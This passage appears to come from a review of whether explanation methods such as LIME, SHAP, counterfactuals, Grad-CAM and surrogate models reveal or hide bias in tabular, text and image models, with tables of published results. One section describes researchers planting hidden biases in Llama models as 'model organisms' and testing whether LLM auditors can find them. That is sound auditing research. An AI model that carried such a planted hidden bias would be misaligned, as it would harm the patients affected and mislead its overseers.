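All three methods get the direction of the bias right on all three datasets, but only LIME also ranks the datasets in the order of their parity gaps. SHAP gives Adult the smallest difference, although Adult's gap is larger than California's. DiCE ranks Adult first, although Louisiana's gap is larger. LIME's correct ranking is weak evidence, since a random ordering of three datasets would be right one time in six.

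The results for race are more worrying. On Adult, the forest predicted a high income for White people 9.9 percentage points more often than for Black people. The difference in LIME's scores for race was practically zero (0.002), while the difference in SHAP's was −0.092, as if being Black had been an advantage. DiCE changed the race of Black people 66 points more often than that of White people. Depending on the method, an auditor could therefore have concluded that the model was unaffected by race, favoured Black people or strongly favoured White people.

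SHAP's scores seem to reflect only the part of the gap that comes from the model's use of the protected attribute itself. When Papanikou and colleagues retrained the forests without sex, the gap between men and women shrank by 1.3 points on Adult, 4.4 in California and 12.7 in Louisiana. The SHAP differences rank the three datasets in the same order. When the forests were retrained without race, the racial gap on Adult grew slightly, to 10.2 points. Adult also records family relationships, which largely reveal a person's sex, so the forest could treat men and women differently while making little use of the sex column.

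Results on the COMPAS data support the claim about direction. There the model disadvantaged men by 22 points and African Americans by 32.5 points. The scores reversed accordingly, and being male now counted against a person under both LIME and SHAP. Papanikou and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced the random forests with XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees.

Averaging the scores without their signs can show that a feature is important but hide which group it harms. LIME's average score for sex on Adult was negative for women and positive for men, but the average of the absolute values was almost the same for both. Jain and colleagues use absolute values in their test for demographic parity, so the test cannot identify the disadvantaged group without a further look at the scores.

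Counterfactuals can also measure effort. Papanikou and colleagues define the burden as the average distance between people with an unfavourable prediction and their counterfactuals. On Adult it was 5.11 for women and 3.91 for men, and 5.62 for Black people and 4.05 for White people. Their figures contain exceptions to their claim that the burden was consistently larger for women and Black people. Among people in Louisiana whom the model wrongly placed in the low-income class, men had the larger burden, at 3.62 against 3.20 for women. Among those it rightly placed there, the burden was 20.64 for men and 5.42 for women. The 20.64 may well be an outlier or a misprint, as may a figure of 22.98 for some Black Californians, because all the other burdens lie between 2 and 6. Even without these two figures, differences in burden do not follow the parity gap. Louisiana has the largest parity gap between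 men and women but the smallest difference in burden, at 0.20 compared with 1.20 on Adult.

### Finding individual biased predictions

Averages like these cannot identify which decisions depended on a person's group. Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations can, using hate-speech detectors and online comments that mention a race, gender or religion without slurs. For each comment, they compared individual unfairness, which is how much the detector's output changes when only the group changes, with the score that an explanation method gave to the word naming the group. If explanations reveal bias, the two should be correlated.

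The study tested 16 variants of explanation methods, not including LIME, on five language models that are small by current standards. Occlusion hides a word and records how much the output changes. Attention scores come from the weights the model uses to combine information from different words. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. This gives a list of values, which can be reduced to a single score by taking their mean or their length as a vector. DecompX tracks each word's contribution through the layers of the network, and Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP scores from altered copies of the text.

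The table shows some of the results for racial bias in two of the models. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an older model, as a classifier, and asked Qwen3-4B, a chat model, whether each comment was toxic. "Detection" is the correlation between the scores and individual unfairness. Comprehensiveness tests faithfulness by hiding the highest-ranked words.

| Method | BERT: detection | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: detection | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
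|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | not tried | not tried |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and methods based on the length of a gradient did best on Qwen3-4B. Taking the mean of the same gradient instead of its length removed most of the signal. Wang and colleagues think this is because the mean depends on getting the direction of each contribution right. Kernel SHAP did poorly on BERT and found almost nothing on Qwen3-4B, so good results with SHAP on census tables don't carry over to text.

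Even a correlation of 0.32 can be useful. Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's predictions into two halves by the length of the gradient for the identity word. Changing the group moved the output by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients, compared with 0.09 in the other half. A reviewer without time to check every prediction could find nearly all of the bias by checking only the half with longer gradients.

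The pattern was similar for sentiment analysis on 1,000 tweets that mention men or women, and for language models that had not been trained on human values. It also held under a realistic restriction, in which the researchers looked only at the scores for a few pronouns such as "he" and "she" but still measured unfairness with a list of 222 words for each gender. Correlations were low mainly in models with little individual unfairness.

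The success of occlusion is partly circular. Individual unfairness is the change in output when another group's name replaces the identity word, and an occlusion score is the change when a blank replaces it, so a close correlation between them is unsurprising. Anyone who can hide the word can also swap it and measure the unfairness directly. The gradient is closer to independent evidence, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

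### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues then tested whether they could use the same scores to pick the fairest of several models. They had seven versions of each classifier and four of each chat model, including some they had tried to make less biased. They averaged the scores on identity words over a validation set of a few hundred comments, ranked the versions by this average, and compared the ranking with the versions' individual unfairness on other comments. For comparison, they also ranked the versions by individual unfairness measured directly on the validation set.

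Direct measurement performed best. It ranked the versions of the chat models in exactly the right order, though this is easier with four versions than with seven. Some explanation methods did well for one model and one kind of bias, but none matched direct measurement consistently, and many took more computing time than direct measurement.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's explanations distribute their scores. A high score on "Muslim" may therefore mark one of a model's more biased predictions but mean something else in another model. That would limit what a regulator, for example, could learn by comparing explanations of two lenders' models.

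Wang and colleagues also tested group fairness by trying to predict which model versions would have the largest differences between groups in accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Neither the explanations nor the same differences measured on the validation set predicted this better than chance. With a few hundred comments, the group measures were probably too noisy to rank models that differed only slightly.

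### Whether faithfulness helps

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful an explanation method is and how well it reveals bias. On BERT, DecompX did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two standard tests of faithfulness, but attention detected bias much better. Wang and colleagues advise against choosing a method for fairness work based on its faithfulness results alone.

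"No clear link" may slightly overstate the case. Across the 15 methods tried on each model, the correlation between comprehensiveness and detection is about 0.2 for BERT and 0.5 for Qwen3-4B. Both are positive, although 15 methods are too few to rule out chance. Occlusion without signs also distorts the comparison for BERT. It ranks words highly whether they push towards the prediction or away from it, so the effects of hiding its top words partly cancel. Its low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its score for any word is wrong.

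The larger problem is that the standard tests judge the scores of all the words in a comment, while detecting bias depends on the score of one word. A method could therefore do badly on the tests even if it scores "Muslim" correctly. The tests also measure how the detector's output changes when words are hidden, whereas individual unfairness means that the output changes when one group is replaced with another. For example, hiding the first word of "Muslims ruined this town" removes the group being blamed, so the detector may reasonably rate the comment as less likely to be hateful. A faithful explanation would then give "Muslims" a high score, even if the detector would treat the same comment about Christians identically.

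These results weaken the view that faithfulness is what matters, but only for faithfulness as researchers usually measure it. An explanation that reported everything that drove a decision would have to report any direct influence of the person's group. But a good average score on comprehensiveness and sufficiency doesn't guarantee accuracy about the group's influence. The same caution applies to Papanikou and colleagues, who tested LIME, SHAP and DiCE by replacing the highest-ranked features with their averages. All three methods beat a random ranking, which the researchers took as grounds for some trust, but they disagreed about whether race mattered on the Adult dataset.

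### Planted bias in image models

A more direct test is to build models with a known amount of bias and see whether their explanations show it. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses in photographs. They varied the proportion of men among the doctors from all to none, and did the reverse for the nurses.

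Tong and Kagal tested two explanation methods. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. They inspected 200 such images for each network by eye and counted an explanation as biased if it highlighted the face, the hair or headwear worn by one sex. TCAV takes example pictures of a concept, such as men, and calculates the percentage of doctor images in which that concept contributes strongly to the answer "doctor". Tong and Kagal took the difference between its results for men and for women as a sign of bias.

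| Men to women among the doctors | Unfairness (accuracy gap) | Grad-CAM explanations that showed bias | TCAV difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| Equal | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| All women | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

Grad-CAM was almost useless for estimating the bias. The unfairness varied by a factor of thirteen, while the share of suspicious explanations stayed between 16% and 20%, a range that sampling error alone could produce. Grad-CAM often highlighted faces even for the balanced network. An auditor who saw only that network's explanations might well have raised a false alarm, one of the two failures that Dai and colleagues want explanations to avoid.

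TCAV clearly separated the balanced network from the other four, but it did not measure how biased those four were. The network trained on three male doctors for every female one had a larger difference than the network trained only on female doctors, although its unfairness was a seventh as large. The example pictures showed mostly white people, so the concept of "man" partly measured race.

Tong and Kagal found a better measure based on Grad-CAM. Among the images with suspicious explanations, they compared how often the network was wrong in each subgroup. The differences were 59.6 for the network trained only on male doctors, 39.3 for the one trained only on female doctors and between 10.8 and 17.6 for the rest. But this measure requires knowing the sex and true occupation of everyone in the pictures, which is enough to calculate the accuracy gap without explanations. They concluded that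 explanations were worse than a manual audit at estimating the degree of bias and saved little work.

Part of the difficulty is that highlighting a face doesn't show which of its features the network used. The problem is worse in medical images. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) points out that people often cannot recognise sex or race in a scan, although networks can. A radiologist looking at a highlighted part of a brain therefore cannot tell whether the network is responding to disease or to sex.

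In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) avoid reading the images by eye. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in portraits, fluid around the lungs in X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using data in which each trait was linked with sex. In the hair data, 4,975 of the 5,000 blond people were women and 4,975 of the 5,000 others were men. For each biased network, they trained two more for comparison, one that did the same task with roughly balanced data and one that recognised sex.

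They divided the images into regions and used Grad-CAM to rank the regions by their importance to each network, taking the median rank over all test images. If the biased network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex-recognising network more closely than the task itself can explain. To measure this, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings after removing what the balanced network's ranking could predict. With ResNet50, one standard type of network, this correlation was about 0.96 for hair, 0.91 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

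Unlike the suspicious faces in Tong and Kagal's experiment, this measure followed the strength of the bias. Achara and colleagues gradually raised the share of exceptions, such as blond men, in the training data to 40%. As they did, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for hair, while accuracy for the worst-off group rose. Grad-CAM's explanations therefore contained information about the degree of bias, but the researchers could find it only by pooling results from many images and comparing them with a balanced network's.

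Achara and colleagues also tested a common alternative, which is to check how well a simple classifier can predict a person's sex from the network's internal features. For hair, the classifier's AUC was nearly the same in the biased network (0.98) and the balanced one (0.97), so the method failed to tell them apart. A network can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it, and finding that information is poor evidence of bias.

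The method needs a balanced dataset that records everyone's sex, and anyone who has one can compare accuracy between groups directly. The explanations also show where in the image the problem lies. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the regions they had identified, which improved accuracy for the worst-off group without retraining. Their method also assumes that the images line up, so that a given region always shows the same part of the body. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects to this kind of pooling because a network may rely on an irrelevant cue in different places in different images. It proposes sorting the images into groups with similar patterns instead.

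Some biases cannot appear in the explanation of an image because the model is responding to something the image lacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could highlight only what was in the picture, so it did not reveal the role of the patch. Tracing the mistake back to the most influential training images did. A hiring model that rewards membership of a men's golf club would raise the same difficulty, since the CV of a woman who was never a member contains nothing about the club to highlight.

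### Planted bias in language models

Researchers also plant faults in language models, creating what they call model organisms, to test methods for finding those faults. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to each have one of three biases when answering medical questions. Some versions tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained only the models' answers, not their reasoning. In 163 versions, the bias was strong enough and appeared mostly when the patient belonged to the relevant group.

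Another language model then acted as auditor. It received ten of the biased model's answers, had 15 turns to test that model on invented cases, and then described any bias it had found. A third model graded this description from 1 to 5. In some runs the auditor also had tools for looking inside the biased model, such as a list of the words the model's internal activity was leading towards.

The auditor's success depended heavily on the type of bias, with racial bias the easiest to find, then bias about women, then bias about age. All of the tools for looking inside the models helped with racial bias, but one that pushes the model towards honesty lowered the average grade for age bias by 0.21. Without tools, the auditor did best on models whose written reasoning openly used the patient's group (a correlation of 0.79). All 163 models were biased, so the grades do not measure how often the auditor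 would have accused a fair one.

A method that finds a planted bias may do better or worse on a bias that a model has picked up from ordinary data. Wang, Bau and Wallace show that the training used to plant a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. The amount of damage was correlated with how easily others could find the behaviour, although the researchers did not establish that one caused the other. Among the models with the racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge produced more internal words related to the bias. Among the models with the bias about women, those that had stayed better at conversation produced fewer such words.

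## How a simplified copy of the model blurs differences between groups

A surrogate can fail to show a model's bias even when nobody means to hide it. It is easier to read than the model because it leaves out details, and one of those details may be that the model treats two groups differently.

### One cut-off instead of two

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses a person's group, a score, and another feature that correlates with the group. The model approves members of group 0 if they score above 6 and members of group 1 if they score above 5. If the groups are equally large, a surrogate that uses one cut-off for everyone will set it at about 5.5, which is wrong for both groups.

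Suppose 100 people from each group have scores spread evenly between 5 and 6. Everyone else gets the same decision from the model whatever their group, so they don't affect the choice of cut-off. With a cut-off of 5.5, the copy refuses 50 members of group 1 whom the model approves, and approves 50 members of group 0 whom the model refuses. With a cut-off of 5.2, these errors number 20 and 80. Any cut-off between 5 and 6 produces 100 errors in total, so counting errors gives no reason to prefer one over another, and a method that averages over the two groups ends up near the middle.

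If only 54 of the 200 people belong to group 0 (27%, the minority's share in Dai and colleagues' example), a cut-off of 5.5 still produces 100 errors, but a cut-off of 5 produces only 54, all in the minority. A method that maximizes agreement with the model will therefore move towards the majority's cut-off. When Dai and colleagues applied LIME, its cut-off was close to 5 for everyone, including the minority.

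A member of the minority who scored 4.8 would conclude from this explanation that she needs slightly more than 5. She could raise her score to 5.4 and be refused again. She also wouldn't learn that people in the other group need a point less than she does. Any single cut-off applies the same rule to both groups, so it can't show that the model treats them differently.

Dai and colleagues suggest that the two cut-offs in the example might come from an attempt to make the model fairer, in which case the surrogate would hide a correction for bias rather than prejudice.

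Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to LIME's use of sparse linear models, and suggest that shallow decision trees might do better. The sparsity is probably more to blame than the linearity, because a linear surrogate that kept group membership could copy this model exactly, by adding one point to the score of everyone in group 1 and approving totals above 6. A tree would also need enough depth to split on group membership, and trees are not always more faithful than linear models. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared several surrogates on a diabetes dataset and found a fidelity of 0.562 for an ordinary decision tree, 0.886 for a linear model, and 0.920 for a hybrid of a tree and a neural network.

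### How few errors can hide a gap

It is possible to work out how much bias a surrogate could lose. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the model approves, $q_g$ the share that the surrogate approves, and $d_g$ the share of the group on which the two disagree. Each disagreement adds or removes one approval, so the two approval rates in a group cannot differ by more than $d_g$. It follows that

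$$\bigl|(q_1-q_0)-(p_1-p_0)\bigr|\le|q_1-p_1|+|q_0-p_0|\le d_1+d_0$$

The surrogate's demographic parity gap can differ from the model's by at most the sum of two shares: the share of each group for which the surrogate and the model make different predictions. A model that approves 60% of group A and 44% of group B, for example, has a gap of 16 percentage points.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Overall fidelity |
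|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 44% | 16 points | |
| Surrogate wrong on 8% of each group | 52% | 52% | 0 points | 92% |
| Surrogate wrong on 8% of each group, in the opposite directions | 68% | 36% | 32 points | 92% |
| Surrogate wrong only on 16% of B, which is a tenth of the population | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 98.4% |

With 92% fidelity in each group, a surrogate can erase the gap or double it. In the last row, which is more worrying, the surrogate erases the gap by wrongly approving 16 of the 100 members of group B, and it copies the model's decision on the other 984 people. If B made up only 1% of the population, the surrogate could erase the same gap with an overall fidelity of 99.84%. An overall fidelity below 100% therefore can't guarantee that a surrogate has kept a model's bias against a small group.

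Fidelity by group is more informative. In the last row it is 100% for A and 84% for B, a difference that anyone who checked would notice. Fidelity of 99% in both groups would guarantee that the surrogate's gap is within two points of the model's. But equal fidelity alone does not guarantee that the gaps are close, since the surrogate that erased the gap with errors in both groups had 92% fidelity in each.

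The effect of a surrogate's errors on the parity gap depends on their direction. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that the surrogate's parity gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average signed errors, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1. In the table's second row, the averages are −8 points for A and +8 for B, so the gap changes by 16 points. If a surrogate made equally many errors in both directions within each group, the parity gap would be unchanged even at low fidelity.

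A local surrogate's average fidelity can also mislead, because it is taken over altered copies around a single case. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which local surrogates agreed with the model markedly less near the case itself than across the whole neighbourhood. Most of the copies lay farther away, where agreement was better. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME had the advantage in average fidelity, but that the ranking of methods changed when the comparison covered only the cases each explanation describes. A high average can therefore hide errors in a small group and in the part of the neighbourhood the reader cares about.

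### Measured differences in fidelity

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much fidelity differs between real groups. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, then explained every model with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates. The surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. None of the models or surrogates used the protected attribute.

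The table gives their results for the neural networks. The fidelity gap is the difference between groups in how often the surrogate agrees with the network. For the bar exam, which involves five racial groups, it is the average difference over all pairs of groups. The signed error is the quantity in their theorem.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME: fidelity gap | LIME: difference in signed error | Tree: fidelity gap | Tree: difference in signed error | Network's parity gap |
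|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

The additive model's fidelity gaps ranged from 0.6 to 7.3 percentage points. When the models being explained were logistic regressions, which are easier to imitate, no method had a gap above 4.5 points. On the bar exam data, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group was 21.4 points below its average over everyone. Overall fidelity was a poor indicator of such gaps. For example, on the income data, LIME reproduced the network's decisions with an AUC of 0.957 but agreed with the network far less often for one sex than for the other.

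A surrogate can have a large fidelity gap and still keep the bias. On the income data, LIME's signed errors differed by only 0.8 points between men and women, so its predicted probabilities kept nearly all of the network's parity gap on average. On the bar exam data, the surrogates could have lost up to about a third of the gap. On the intensive care data, where the fidelity gaps were among the smallest, the signed errors were almost as large as the network's own parity gap. They could have erased that gap or nearly doubled it, but the published figures omit the direction of the errors.

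For the income result, Balagopalan and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever the probabilities from LIME and the network fell on different sides of 50%. Small errors in probability can therefore change many decisions. If most of those decisions changed in the same direction, comparing yes-or-no decisions could give a very different parity gap from comparing average probabilities.

SHAP's fidelity gaps were zero in every setting where it could use all the features. This doesn't show that its explanations were equally good for everyone, because SHAP's scores always add up to the right total, even when they are assigned to the wrong features. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to some of the features, as people often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps also grew as the number of features fell.

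The group with the worst explanations was not always a minority. Across 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate, the largest group had the lowest fidelity seven times, the smallest group six times and a group in between three times. The two-threshold example shows one way a minority can get worse explanations, but it is a poor guide to which group gets them in practice.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated how these gaps might affect law school admissions. An imaginary admissions officer sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar and an explanation that may be poor. As the fidelity gap between men and women widened, so did the gap in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year could get the wrong decision because of the fidelity gap. But they took two of the four key probabilities from an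 experiment with beer reviews and chose the other two because they seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that the result depends on strong assumptions and needs testing with real users.

### Other kinds of difference in quality

The same year, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, separated the question of whether an explanation accurately shows how fair the model is from the question of whether the explanation method works equally well for every group. They studied the second. In their example, a diagnostic model wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. The explanations show this for male patients, but for female patients they show fever and heart rate instead. Doctors learn to distrust the model's diagnoses of men but keep accepting its mistakes about women.

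They tested six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on logistic regressions and neural networks trained on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset of Portuguese school students. They measured fidelity in two ways, both using the five features that an explanation ranks highest. The first, which works only for logistic regressions, compares those five with the features that have the largest weights in the model. The second adds a little noise to all the other features and measures how much the prediction changes. A large change means the explanation has missed something important. They also measured stability (whether similar people get similar explanations), consistency (whether repeated runs give the same explanation) and sparsity (how many features have a score large enough to matter).

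Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Fidelity, comparison with the model's weights | 2 of 18 |
| Fidelity, noise test | 11 of 36 |
| Sparsity | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency | 1 of 36 |

Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 162 tests. Dai and colleagues also report that 20 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and method (56%) had a significant difference on at least one measure. Each combination was tested on four or five measures, so if the tests were independent and there were no real differences, about a fifth of the combinations would still have at least one significant result.

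The researchers conclude that differences are more likely when the model is complex. Their results support this for fidelity, where neural networks had seven of the 11 differences in the noise test. But across all four measures they applied to both types of model, neural networks had 15 differences and logistic regressions had 13. The choice of explanation method mattered more. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a neutral input, showed significant differences in a third of its comparisons, and SHAP did in 30%. LIME showed them in 11%, and MAPLE, another method based on local surrogates, in 4%.

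Some of these differences can reflect the model itself rather than a fault in the explanation. Dai and colleagues always attribute unequal fidelity and unequal consistency to the explanation method, but sparsity may differ because the model uses more features for one group than for another. In that case, an explanation that listed the same number of features for both groups would be less faithful. Unequal sparsity can also be a clue to how the model treats the groups.

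*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) found differences in text models too. It tested six explanation methods on five language models, all small by current standards, mostly using pairs of sentences that differ only in words like "she" and "he". Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes in faithfulness, robustness or complexity, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. These percentages aren't comparable with the 18.5% above, because each test compared hundreds or thousands of sentences and so could detect much smaller differences. Also, on two of the four datasets, the model's task was to identify the gender in the sentence.

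Dhaini and colleagues then trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs of sentences, and more than 80% of runs still showed significant differences. They conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the differences. However, a model trained on balanced data may still handle the two genders differently. A classifier could rely only on female words and predict "male" whenever there are none. Hiding "he" would leave its prediction unchanged, so even a perfect explanation of a male sentence would do badly on a test that hides words. The results give some support to this reading, since for each model the different methods often favoured the same gender on tests of faithfulness.

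A language model can introduce further errors when it turns feature scores into a letter for the applicant. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP scores and the personal details of people who had received unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education. The explanations' faithfulness to the scores differed between groups even when the researchers withheld the protected attribute. Certain feature values, more common in some groups than in others, led the language models to write plausible but false statements. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

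Disclosing the attribute also led the language models to explain less to some groups with a history of discrimination or a stereotype of doing badly, or to describe those groups more negatively. Withholding the attribute mostly solved this problem but not the problem of false statements. Both problems arose even though the predictive models had not used the protected attributes and the SHAP scores were the same in every version.

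### Causes

The two-threshold example suggests that fidelity gaps should be largest where a model applies different rules to different groups. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this and three other possible causes. They generated artificial data so that they could vary one cause at a time, trained logistic regressions and neural networks on it, and explained the models with LIME.

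| Cause | Largest fidelity gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|
| One group is rare in the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| The training data covers only part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| A feature relates to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |

All four maxima came from neural networks. The gap for logistic regressions stayed below one point when the relation between feature and outcome differed strongly between groups. A logistic regression without special terms cannot learn a separate relation for each group, so LIME has no difference of this kind to blur. A small fidelity gap may therefore mean only that the model is too simple to treat the groups differently in this way.

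The gap was 27.6 points when the network did not have the protected attribute, compared with 5.9 points when it did. The other features in the simulation largely revealed the group, so the network could probably still learn a separate rule for each group, but those rules would depend on a complicated combination of features. That would be harder to approximate with LIME's straight line than a rule that uses the group directly. If so, deleting the protected attribute can leave a model's different treatment of groups in place while making that treatment harder to explain.

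The results on real data are less clear. On the Adult income data, Mhasawade and colleagues found a slightly larger gap when the network had the sex column (7.8 points) than when it did not (6.7), the reverse of the simulation. Balagopalan and colleagues had found a gap of 20.6 points on the same dataset, also using LIME and a network without the sex column. The two teams used different networks and LIME settings, which seems to be enough to change the result by a factor of three. Knowing the size of the gap therefore requires measuring it for the model and settings in use.

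Balagopalan and colleagues suspected that the real cause was information about the group in the other features. On the intensive care data, they kept ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex and retrained the models. The fidelity gaps of the two global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. But the retrained models predicted death for only about 3% of patients, and a surrogate can match such a model almost all the time by predicting that everyone survives. The gaps may therefore have shrunk because the features held less information about sex, because the models were easier to copy, or both.

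### Attempts to close the gaps

LIME's altered copies usually have no reliable group label, so Balagopalan and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't need one. They fitted the surrogate once, gave more weight to the copies where its prediction differed from the model's, and fitted it again. For neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one to two points remained even where it helped.

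Balancing the groups helped less. When the decision tree was given equal numbers of examples from each group, most gaps did not shrink significantly, and one grew substantially. Balancing the data used to train the income network reduced LIME's gap from 20.6 points to 19.1. These results fit the simulations of Mhasawade and colleagues, in which a group's size mattered much less than whether the same relation held in every group.

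Making the model itself fairer had a larger effect. After Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the bar exam network's parity gap from 14 to 9 points, the tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, the fidelity gap measured by AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points. When they cut the parity gap to about one point, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, which made it easy to imitate but of little use.

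Closing every fidelity gap would not rule out the surrogate that reports 52% for both groups. The penalty that Dai and colleagues added to LIME in 2021 targets the right quantity, because it penalizes the mismatch in parity gaps, which equals the difference in signed errors by Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that one remedy will work everywhere and recommend telling users about the gaps that remain. To judge whether an explanation hides bias, users also need to know how often the surrogate wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people in each group.

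## How feature scores miss bias carried by other features

A feature score can be correct and still miss a model's bias. The usual SHAP score for sex measures how much a model uses the sex column, but a model can treat men and women very differently without using that column.

### What a score of zero means

Suppose a bank never tells its model an applicant's sex. The model awards one point for each hour worked per week, and all applicants have the same income and debts, so their scores differ only by their hours:

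score = 15 + hours worked per week

The bank lends to applicants who score at least 50 points, which requires working at least 35 hours. Men's hours are spread evenly from 30 to 50 and women's from 20 to 40, so the bank approves 75% of men and 25% of women, a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points. Sex has no score in an explanation of this model because it isn't an input. If the bank added sex as an input with a weight of zero, SHAP as people usually compute it would score sex at zero for every applicant.

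This example refutes the assumption, made in Jain and colleagues' COMPAS test, that demographic parity is equivalent to a negligible SHAP score for the protected attribute. Mougan, State and colleagues proved in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) that the two are equivalent if the model is linear and its features are statistically independent. In such a model, sex scores zero for everyone only if its weight is zero. Because the other features contain no information about sex, the model then can't produce different results for men and women. But working hours, like most features that lenders and employers use, do contain information about sex.

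The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose half the applicants are women, and the bank tries to close the gap by adding ten points to every woman's score.

| Bank's rule | SHAP score for sex | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per hour | 0 for everyone | 75% | 25% |
| One point per hour, plus ten points for women | +5 for women, −5 for men | 75% | 75% |

Anyone who required a negligible score would pass the rule with the 50-point gap and fail the rule with no gap. The second rule's score is not zero because the bank refuses a man who works 34 hours but lends to a woman who works the same hours. The score doesn't show whether either sex gets fewer loans overall, or whether the bank has a good reason for treating them differently.

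In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. They trained a model on the Adult income data, then trained a correction to reduce its parity gap between men and women. In the corrected model, the effects of sex and family relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features.

Whether such an offset corrects discrimination depends on how the data were generated. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) tested several methods for making models fairer on simulated decisions. When the decisions discriminated directly, two methods that use the protected attribute counteracted the discrimination and kept accuracy high. In another simulation, the decisions depended only on a feature correlated with the attribute, and there was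 no discrimination to correct. The same two methods then introduced what Grabowicz and colleagues call reverse discrimination, and lost accuracy. The attribute influenced the model in both simulations, so a non-zero score alone could not show whether the model was correcting discrimination or introducing it.

### What happens when developers delete the attribute

Papanikou and colleagues retrained their random forests once without the sex feature and once without the race feature. The table compares the gaps between groups before and after each feature was removed. The gap in equal opportunity covers only people who actually earned more than $50,000.

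| Dataset and deleted attribute | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Equal opportunity gap before | Equal opportunity gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| California, sex | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Louisiana, sex | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.043 |
| Adult, race | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.016 |
| California, race | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
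| Louisiana, race | 0.261 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.041 |

Accuracy fell by less than three points in every case. Deleting the sex column helped least on Adult, probably because that dataset contains the best proxies for sex. Sex correlates strongly with marital status, family relationship and occupation in Adult, but mainly with occupation in the other two datasets, which have no column for family relationship.

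After the deletion, the SHAP and LIME scores of features that correlate with sex went up. On Adult, the scores for marital status and family relationship rose most. The importance of race also rose slightly for women, so removing one protected attribute can make a model rely more on another.

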